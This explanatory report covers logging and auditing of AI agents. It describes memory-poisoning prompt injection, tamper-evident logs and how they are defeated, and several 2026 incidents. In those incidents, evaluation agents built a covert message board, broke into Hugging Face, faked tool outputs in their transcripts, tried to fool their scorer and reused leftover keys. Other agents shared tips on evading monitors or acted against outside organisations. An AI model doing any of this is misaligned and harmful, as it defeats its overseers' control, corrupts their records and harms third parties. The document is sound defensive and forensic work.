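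Attacks of this kind work on widely used assistants. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that text planted in outside content got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to save false memories about the user, which could later affect the models' tool use. Adding warnings to the prompt helped only some models. Chu found that none of the benchmarks published up to April 2026 tested threats that build up across sessions, so measurements are few and recent. MemoryDojo and *MemSecBench* (2026) have begun to test these threats. In *MemSecBench*, every tested combination of harness and model was vulnerable to at least one memory attack.

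A stored instruction can also cause harm without an attacker. MemSecBench gives the example of a company adding a new vendor, where the memory system saves a temporary instruction without its dates and the agent later treats it as a permanent rule. If a clerk wrote "this week, pay the cleaning company without checking the hours", the agent might still be doing so months later. The log should therefore record any time limit given in a memory's source.

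To connect the two sessions, the harness has to give each memory an identifier and log both ends of its use:

```
Monday   memory write   memory-33  from call-201 (outside-sender)
Friday   memory recall  memory-33  into session-2026-04-10-02
Friday   call-241       add_payee  account from memory-33
```

An investigator can now trace the account number back to Monday's email, and a monitor could hold the payment because the number came from an outside sender. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the company must keep Monday's text for as long as the memory exists, or the last link will point to missing text. If the harness merges `memory-33` with other notes, the new memory must list all its sources and keep the lowest of their trust labels.

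SEAgent handles part of this with its own memory. It stores users' requests and tool results unchanged, with their origin. When it recalls one, it restores the matching arrow in the graph, so Friday's session would again contain a path from `read_inbox` to `add_payee`. This protection probably wouldn't cover a note the agent saved in an ordinary file. When the agent read the file on Friday, the path would start at the file tool, which the company may well have labelled as trusted.

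Sessions can also affect each other through the environment. If the agent had added the thief's account on Monday and paid it on Friday, the log would record both steps as tool calls, and the company could connect them by searching all sessions for the same account. A monitor could connect them only if it kept its list of newly added payees between sessions.

Memory records show what was in the prompt, but not which part led the model to act. Friday's session might have recalled five memories about the supplier. An investigator could test each memory by rerunning the session without it, but *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that this takes a full rerun for every memory. It also describes attacks that spread an instruction over several memories, each harmless by itself, so an investigator who reads them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

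## Protecting the record from tampering, and the people in it from exposure

An investigator who traces Friday's payment back to Monday's email relies on records that have been stored for days. Other investigations rely on records stored for months. In that time, an employee might edit an entry to hide a mistake, or a thief with access to the company's systems might delete the evidence. The agent could also alter or delete records if it follows instructions in an email and one of its tools can reach the log. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Text planted in the feedback makes the agent send a database command that deletes a table called `audit_log`.

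According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents log to a simple JSON file that a malicious tool can overwrite. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies deploying agents protect their logs and make them *tamper-evident*, meaning that a later check will reveal any change. The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is with a hash chain.

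### How a hash chain reveals a change

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a hash chain, each record contains the digest of the record before it. Sharif gives this formula for the Agent Audit Trail:

```
prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N-1))))
```

The harness computes each record's `prev_hash` from the complete previous record, including that record's own `prev_hash`. JCS, a standard way of writing JSON, puts the fields in a fixed order and the numbers in a fixed format, so that any two programs produce the same bytes for the same record. SHA-256 turns those bytes into a digest, and `hex` writes the digest as 64 characters. The first record of a session has no predecessor, so its `prev_hash` is null.

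Here are three records from the session in which the agent paid the thief, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

```
record 0   session start                              prev_hash  null
record 1   send_money  bank-account-9902  4,900 EUR   prev_hash  a41c
record 2   get_transactions                           prev_hash  7be0
```

Suppose an accomplice in the company changes the account in record 1 to the paper supplier's real one. An auditor then checks the chain:

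1. Record 0 has a null `prev_hash`, as it should.
2. The digest of record 0 is `a41c`, which matches record 1.
3. The digest of record 1 is now `d95f`, but record 2 contains `7be0`, so the check fails at record 2.

The failure appears one record after the change. It doesn't show the original account number or who replaced it, so the company also needs an untouched copy of the log. A crash or a faulty disk can also break a chain, so Sharif requires software to keep the broken chain along with anything it recovers.

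### What a chain can't reveal

An accomplice who can edit the log can also repair the chain. After changing record 1, they put its new digest, `d95f`, in record 2, compute a new digest for record 2, and continue to the end of the session. They need no secret, because the formula is public. By Sharif's estimates, each record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so repairing a thousand would take about a tenth of a second.

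The newest records are vulnerable even without this effort. No later record contains the digest of the last one, so someone can change it, or delete the last twenty records, and the rest of the chain will still pass verification. Under the draft, a session should end with a closing record, so a missing one is suspicious, but a session that crashed would also lack one.

The Agent Audit Trail also starts a new chain for every session, so someone can delete a whole session without leaving a broken chain. A company can detect such deletions by numbering its sessions and keeping the list of numbers somewhere else. No chain can reveal a call that the harness never logged. An auditor can find such a call only by comparing the log with a second record, such as the bank's list.

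### Signatures, Merkle trees and a digest kept elsewhere

A digital signature prevents the accomplice from repairing the chain. The harness signs each record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The accomplice could still compute new digests but couldn't sign the changed records. This works only if the accomplice can't use the private key, for example because a separate signing service holds it. Signatures are optional in Sharif's draft. They also don't prevent someone from deleting the newest records, because the signatures on the remaining ones stay valid.

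Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for its agent toolkit, protects the log file with a keyed hash, which uses the same secret key to create and check each value. This is adequate inside a company, but anyone who can check such a log can also forge it, so it wouldn't convince an outsider. In the tutorial's sample code for storing the log in a database, the integrity check is a placeholder that always reports success. If a company copied the code without finishing it, its log would pass every check even after tampering.

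A Merkle tree makes it possible to check one record without reading the others. The software hashes each record, then hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats this until only one digest is left, called the root. For four records with digests h1 to h4:

```
left  = H(h1, h2)
right = H(h3, h4)
root  = H(left, right)
```

To prove that record 3 belongs to the batch, the company gives an auditor record 3, h4 and `left`. The auditor computes h3, then `right`, then the root, and compares the result with a root they already trust. For a batch of 1,000 records, the proof requires only ten such digests, and the auditor does not need to see the other 999 payments.

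Both a chain and a tree need to be checked against a trusted digest that the accomplice can't change. Sharif recommends sending a digest of each finished session, the `session_hash`, to a separate system that only accepts additions. The invoice company could send it to its outside accountants. If the accomplice rewrote the session a week later, the new digest wouldn't match the accountants' copy. Anything the accomplice changed before the digest left the company would go undetected, so the company should send digests during long sessions too. If a company can add only one protection to its chain, sending digests outside is probably the best choice, because it can detect rewriting and, for records that the digest covers, truncation.

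### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built and tested software that combines these methods. It chains every event, builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events, and then chains the roots:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

*M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, and the double bar means the software joins the two values before hashing them. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next *R* no longer matches the batches that remain. The software publishes each *R* on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls.

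The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two:

| Tampering | Caught by the hash chain | With Merkle trees | With published digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing two parties different versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed only edits to the last event, which is one in 10,000 in a full log, so the 90% doesn't mean that it misses a tenth of all edits. But in another way the result is too favourable, because the simulated attacker evidently didn't recompute the later digests. An attacker who did would defeat the plain chain every time, and could also rebuild the Merkle trees if they were in the same store. Only the published digests offer real protection against someone who controls the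 store.

In synthetic workloads, recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary JSON log. The slowest 1% took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software closes a batch and signs its digest after every hundredth event. On 38 real events from coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds to plain logging.

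Publishing the digests of 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation on a test network and assumed the prices. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer events unprotected. If an agent produces one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events open to rewriting. A batch of 10 reduces this to ten seconds but raises the cost on the cheaper network to $22.95.

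The invoice company doesn't need a blockchain. The researchers think a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and they suggest a timestamping service or a shared transparency log for parties that can agree on one in advance. A public ledger is useful when two companies are in dispute and never agreed on whom to trust. It holds only digests, so if the company loses the logged events, the ledger proves that a log existed but can't restore it.

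### AEGIS

AEGIS is mainly a firewall for tool calls. It intercepts each call, then either allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human, and writes a signed, hash-chained record of the decision. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had assembled. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls; all six were database queries containing an "or" that resembled an attack. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per call.

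None of the reported tests involved altering the log. Nian and colleagues cite the AEGIS results as evidence that tamper-evident logging is feasible, but those results show only that AEGIS checks and blocks calls quickly. The published code also seems to have a gap, because its hash covers the record's identifier, the agent, the tool call, the time and the previous hash, but not the decision to allow or block the call. If the running software does the same, someone with access to the database could change "block" to "allow" without breaking the chain or invalidating the signature. Sharif's formula avoids this by hashing the complete record.

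These protections add too little delay to justify leaving them out. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts tool checks into an operating system's kernel, reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained record. Sharif estimates about 2 milliseconds for a signed record. Yuan and colleagues put a typical model response at 1 to 30 seconds, so the clerk wouldn't notice even the longer delay.

### What to keep readable

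The details that help an investigator would also help a thief. The invoice agent's log contains suppliers' bank details, and the stored results of `read_inbox` may include job applications, sick notes and passwords. But a monitor can't check whether the company has paid an account before unless it has some way to compare account numbers. The company can store such values in five ways:

| Form in the log | What a monitor can check | What an investigator can recover | Main weakness |
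|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Anything | Everything | Every reader of the log can see it all |
| Redacted text | Only what is left | Only what is left | Misses some private data and removes some evidence |
| Plain hash | Whether two values are equal | Values that are easy to guess | Anyone else can guess them too |
| Keyed hash | Whether two values are equal | Guessable values, with the key | A stolen key makes guessing possible again |
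| Encrypted text in a restricted store | Anything, if the monitor has a key | Everything, with permission | Someone has to manage the keys |

Redaction usually relies on patterns, which are unreliable. AEGIS's published code includes a credit card pattern that matches 13 to 16 digits in a row, with optional spaces. If an email contained a German bank account number in the usual groups of four, the pattern would remove 16 digits and label them a credit card, so the log would no longer identify the payee. The pattern doesn't match the same number written without spaces, so the log would expose it.

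Plain hashes offer less privacy than they seem to, because anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the log. If the company has 300 suppliers and pays each up to 5,000 euros, there are 500,000 possible amounts in cents and 150 million combinations of payee and amount. At Sharif's estimate of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, an ordinary computer could try all of them in 25 minutes. The Agent Audit Trail stores a call's arguments as plain hashes, so an employee with the supplier list could probably reconstruct many of the payments.

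A keyed hash combines the value with a secret key before hashing, so guessing is useless without the key. The same account still produces the same hash each time, which is all the payee rule needs. A monitor could establish that the thief's account had never appeared in the payment history without storing either account number in readable form. The harness should remove spaces before hashing so that an account number matches however it is spaced, and it has to keep using the same key so that old and new payments to the same supplier match. A keyed hash only shows whether two values are equal, so a daily limit still needs readable amounts.

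An encrypted store keeps the full text for cases that need it. Shah and Kathrotia's *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and a restricted or encrypted store for arguments and transcripts. The Agent Flight Recorder can narrow access further. It derives a key for each batch from a master key, and a key for each event from the batch key, so the company can give an auditor the keys to only three events out of a thousand. This limit depends on the company's cooperation, because anyone who obtains the batch key, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch.

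The invoice company could sensibly keep the tool, amount and decision readable, replace the account number with a keyed hash, and put the full arguments and emails in the encrypted store. Passwords and access tokens shouldn't be in either place. The harness has to remove them before it writes the record, because removing them later would break the chain.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks developers to log reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude these traces because they differ between models and may contain private data, and because a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. If the invoice company keeps the traces, they belong in the encrypted store, since the model may repeat in them anything it has read.

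### Deleting personal data from a chained log

A person may have a legal right to have their data erased, but deleting a record breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is a *tombstone*, a record that replaces the original and marks it as deleted. The tombstone includes the original's digest, which the verifier accepts instead of computing one.

Tombstones make it easy to hide evidence. An accomplice could replace the record of the 4,900-euro payment with a tombstone that gives data protection as the reason, and copy the required digest from the next record. The chain would still pass verification, and an auditor would see the gap but couldn't tell it from a lawful deletion. A company that uses tombstones should therefore keep a signed approval for each one outside the log.

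It's better to keep personal data out of the chain from the start. If the chained record contains only a keyed hash and a pointer, the company can erase the text from the encrypted store without changing the record. It could also destroy the decryption key, but in the Agent Flight Recorder's design, destroying one event's key isn't enough because it can be derived again from the batch key. The company would have to replace the batch key and preserve access to the other events separately. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law. Compliance may also depend on what the remaining metadata reveals.

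### How much storage the log needs

At 512 bytes a record, a session with 1,000 records takes up about half a megabyte, so 200 such sessions would add about 102 megabytes a day, or 37 gigabytes a year. Sharif expects compression to shrink archived records to between a tenth and a fifth of their size, which would reduce a year's log to between 4 and 7 gigabytes.

The stored content takes up far more space. If each record pointed to a 50-kilobyte tool result, a session would need another 50 megabytes, about a hundred times the size of the log. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of screenshots per thousand steps. A keyed hash can't replace a screenshot that an auditor needs to see, so they suggest storing only the relevant part of the screen or only what changed between images, or blacking out personal data first.

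### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its sale, and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against tampering.

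Two other articles set out who must keep the logs and for how long. Article 19 applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets a similar minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A company that builds a high-risk agent for its own use could be both a provider and a deployer.

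These duties don't apply yet. An annotated edition of *Article 12* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and a heavier compliance burden than expected. It also provides for guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, which may clarify what a log should contain.

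Sharif's March draft gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Act applies in full. That is now out of date, and it was wrong even before the change, since some rules were not due to apply until August 2027. The draft also misreads Article 12 in several places:

| March draft | The Act |
|---|---|
| Article 12(2) requires logs to follow recognised standards | Article 12 contains no such requirement |
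| Article 12 sets the six-month minimum, in paragraph 1 or paragraph 3 depending on the page | Articles 19(1) and 26(6) set it |
| All high-risk systems must record each period of use, the reference database, the matching input data and the people who verified the result | Article 12(3) requires this only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd |
| Article 12(4) covers credit institutions | Article 12 has no fourth paragraph, and Article 19(2) covers financial institutions |

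Even for biometric systems, the draft's format might not be enough. Article 12(3) requires a record of the input data that led to a match, but the format records a hash, which doesn't contain the data. A company shouldn't rely on the draft's compliance checklist without reading the Act.

The invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, so the company would have to choose its own retention period, subject to tax and accounting rules. Six months could be too short, because the theft might not be discovered until the annual audit.

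## Reconstructing an incident from the log

Suppose the annual audit uncovers a theft. The paper supplier says it never received the 4,900 euros for its April invoice, although the bank's records list the payment. In this case, the agent saved a stranger's account number on Monday and paid that account on Friday.

Before anything else, the company should suspend the agent and copy the log, the stored results and the agent's memory. Deleting the false note straight away would prevent another theft, but it would also destroy evidence. The investigator then starts from the missing money:

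1. **Find the call that caused the harm.** The bank's transfer identifier leads to `call-242`, a `send_money` call on Friday 10 April. If no call matched, the investigator would have to look for a transfer made outside the logged path.
2. **Trace its inputs backwards.** The amount came from the clerk's request. The account came from `call-241`, which added the payee, then from `memory-33`, and finally from an email that the agent read on Monday in `call-201`.
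3. **Trace its authority backwards.** The policy allowed the transfer because it was under 5,000 euros. The clerk had asked for the invoice to be paid, but no message from the clerk mentions a new account.
4. **Trace the consequences forwards.** This search starts at Monday's email, since the email may have affected other sessions before Friday. The investigator looks for every later use of `memory-33`, every payment to the thief's account by any agent, and anything the agent left behind. The thief's account is still on the payee list, for example.
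5. **Mark each gap.** For every link in the chain, the investigator notes which record supports it and how far that record can be trusted.

The notes from the last step might look like this:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `call-242` made the transfer | Agent log and bank record | Confirmed by two independent records |
| The account came from `memory-33` | Provenance field in `call-241` | Recorded by the harness only |
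| `memory-33` came from Monday's email | Memory record and stored email | Recorded by the harness only |
| The note led the agent to add the account | Order of events and matching number | Inferred |
| The clerk approved the new account | No message found | Unknown until someone asks the clerk |
| Other sessions used the note | No recall records before 10 April | Unknown if the harness didn't yet log recalls |

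The last row is easy to get wrong. If the company began logging memory recalls only on 10 April, an empty search result for earlier dates is not evidence that no recalls happened, so an investigator can't use it to conclude that no other sessions were affected.

### Searching the record as a graph

Following these links by hand is manageable for one payment but slow for thousands of calls. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose storing them as a graph called Agent-BOM, so that a program can follow them. They define it as

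*B* = (*A*, *V*, *E*, *α*),

where *A* is the set of agents, *V* the nodes, *E* the directed links between nodes, and *α* the security attributes attached to both. Some nodes represent things that exist before a run, such as tools, prompts and long-term memory. Others represent what happens during it: an outside input, a goal, a reasoning step, a decision, an action or an observation. The attributes include a node's source, its trust level and whether a user confirmed the action.

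An audit rule has four parts: a node to start from, a path to follow backwards, a path to follow forwards, and the conditions that make the result a violation. Li and colleagues wrote ten such rules, one for each risk in a list published by the security organisation OWASP. Their rule for identity and privilege abuse works roughly like this:

```
start      a reasoning step that claims an unverified permission
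           or plans to skip a confirmation
backwards  the claim came from forged context, poisoned memory
           or an invalid delegation
forwards   the agent carried out a high-privilege action
           outside its permitted scope
violation  if all three conditions hold
```

In a test of this rule, one agent's system prompt contained an instruction to send emails without the user's confirmation. The agent passed the instruction to a second agent, which saved it in memory as a user preference. When a user later asked the second agent to send an email, the agent sent it without confirmation. The audit started from the second agent's reasoning, then traced forwards to the sent email and backwards through the saved memory. Further rules connected the memory to the first agent's message and prompt.

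The rule would probably miss both of the invoice company's main cases. In the theft, the agent had permission to add payees and send 4,900 euros, so it stayed within its permitted scope. The separate rule for tool misuse fits better, because it checks for untrusted text that influenced a call and for effects beyond the user's task. In the split payment of 7,200 euros, the backwards search would find no forged claim, since the agent may have split the payment without outside influence, and the rule only detects escalation that starts from an untrusted source.

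The privilege rule also starts from the model's reasoning, which a company may not have if its provider hides it. The investigator can start from the tool call instead, but will then know less about why the agent made it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that missing records of memory or context leave the graph incomplete, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the collected data. Their evaluation consists of four attack scenarios they staged themselves, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would flag a harmless session.

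### Finding the step responsible

Even with a full transcript, it's hard to identify the step where a run went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports an early result from 2025 on Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed runs by groups of agents. The best of three methods found the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Models that can read very long inputs also did poorly at locating errors in TRAIL, a set of human-annotated traces.

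Identifying the responsible step is difficult partly because "responsible" has several reasonable meanings. In the theft, the agent read a malicious email, saved a false note, added a payee and sent the money. Blocking any of the last three steps would have prevented the loss. An investigator who wants to repair the system might choose the saved note, because that was when the agent first treated a stranger's claim as fact, while the bank would be more interested in the transfer.

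Shah and Kathrotia later traced 98.3% of faulty runs to the right step, using a log designed for the purpose. Because they built both the faults and the log, that figure can't be compared with the earlier 14.2% to measure progress.

It's easier to establish who did something than why it happened. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from the research organisation METR and Redwood Research sampled 100 messages that the agents exchanged and looked for the action that wrote each one. From this sample, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents in its set of transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

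Explaining those agents' behaviour took far more work and gave less certain results. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. The analysis used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI over six days. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it can't rule out that the model gave a misleading account.

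### Checking old sessions against new rules

After the theft, the invoice company might adopt a rule against paying any account that the user didn't mention and the company hasn't paid before. It will then want to know which past sessions would have broken that rule. If the log has separate fields for accounts and amounts, an ordinary program can check this exactly. Other rules require interpreting the user's request, and having a model reread every session for each new rule is expensive.

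In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a cheaper method. One model reads each session once and writes a *ledger*, a short factual account of the actions, recipients, amounts and outcomes. It does this without seeing the rules that will be applied later, and it is instructed not to judge the agent. To check the session against a new rule, a second model reads only the rule and the ledger, then gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

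The cost depends on the number of rules. If *c*(write) is the cost of writing a ledger, and *c*(full) and *c*(ledger) are the costs of one check against the full session and the ledger, the ledger is cheaper once the number of rules *k* satisfies

*k* > *c*(write) / (*c*(full) − *c*(ledger)).

For sessions from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents carry out a hidden side task, writing a ledger and checking it against one rule took about 34,000 tokens. Checking it against another rule took 2,100, compared with 30,100 for rereading the session. The threshold is therefore about 31,900 / 28,000, or 1.14, so the ledger uses fewer tokens overall from the second rule onward. With eight rules, it took about a fifth of the tokens that rereading would have used.

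The researchers tested the method on 900 recorded sessions from three benchmarks, with rules grouped into eight sets. A model with 12 billion parameters did significantly better with a written-out ledger than with the full session on four sets, and they found no significant difference on the other four. The hardest SHADE-Arena rules required the model to combine several facts. The scores below are AUROCs, as in Zavrak's tests of detectors, so guessing would give 0.5:

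| Rule broken | Ledger, 12B model | Full session, 12B model | Full session, 31B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed anyone the user hadn't mentioned | 0.840 | 0.591 | 0.630 |
| Emailed an outside address the user hadn't mentioned | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.588 |
| Put an unmentioned address in a spreadsheet | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.649 |
| Paid more than $100 in total | 0.965 | 0.924 | 0.986 |
| Average | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.713 |

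Most of the gain comes from the first rule. The ledger probably helps there because it puts a few recipients next to the user's request, whereas the full session spreads them over tens of thousands of tokens. The larger model reading full sessions did better on the payment total, and on rules in another benchmark that required counting orders and adding up amounts. A company should use ordinary code for sums.

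Ledgers also lose evidence. They did badly when agents that operate a computer produced long outputs, when rules concerned the content of a message, and when the ledgers didn't record who took each action. If a ledger of Friday's session recorded only that the agent "paid the supplier's new account", nobody could use it to check where the account number came from.

The invoice company could use ledgers to choose which old sessions to examine, then confirm each suspected violation in the original record. It therefore has to keep the originals. It also has to keep the old policy versions, because a payment that breaks May's rule may have been allowed under April's.

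### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion began in evaluations of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service that supplied software packages, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 contains a dated account of the earlier signs:

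| Date | What staff or monitoring tools found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
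| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked credentials, then resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | OpenAI began the investigation that uncovered the intrusion |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials turned up in files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and began containment |

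OpenAI's staff had seen the message board more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They had also responded to two alerts, but their response didn't prevent the break-in. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the board or its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

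OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning more widely and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it's the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, and on 27 June an alert did reach staff, who let the run continue. OpenAI has since addressed this more directly with a rule that responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

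The two companies linked their investigations by comparing records. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI had found. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. Neither company could have established the link as firmly from its own logs alone.

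Tracing the consequences took longer. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that by 30 July OpenAI had disclosed that the agents also accessed four accounts on four other services. The damage had also continued inside OpenAI, where on 19 July agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. An investigator who stopped at the last action against Hugging Face would have missed this.

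### What the Hugging Face records lacked

Some of the evidence was missing or unreliable. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed these and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because the machines running the agents had been reset. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

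The first set of transcripts was much less complete, with about 285 chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents not yet suspected of involvement. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agent had used the main board. METR says it significantly revised its report as more data arrived.

The agents had also tried to falsify the record. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls whose recorded command or result was false. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive.

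These statements are hard to reconcile, and METR's is more specific because it describes altered outputs in the transcripts METR examined. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since it would have preserved the false result exactly as the harness received it. An investigator who suspects such falsification needs a record from another system, such as the machine that ran the command.

The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both groups of investigators had access to the agents' reasoning and still disagreed, so the invoice company shouldn't expect a list of tool calls alone to show why its agent split a payment.

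### Three other cases from 2026

Outsiders sometimes find the evidence first. Fortune (2026) describes a report by independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, on a largely dormant German programming wiki. They attributed more than 15,000 edits over about two months to AI agents exchanging tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. The messages were public, and the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June. About half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Records of the agents' outgoing requests would be much stronger evidence of who ran them.

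The Australian government received a report on 10 September about access to the Medicare portal on 18 June, 84 days earlier. Those two dates don't show what caused the delay. The access may have left no usable record, the record may have gone unread, or someone may have read it in June and reported it late. To tell which happened, an investigator also needs to know when the access was first recorded and when someone first understood the record.

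The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found its own incident sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI detected unusual data transfers from its systems on 28 July. AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

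Cyber Daily reports that AISI opened an investigation within an hour of discovering the activity. The activity had begun on 25 July, so it went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI could reconstruct individual actions afterwards, which suggests that the delay came mainly from people not checking the records sooner.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. So although an investigator could establish what the agents did to outside organisations, they couldn't point to a written instruction that the agents had broken.
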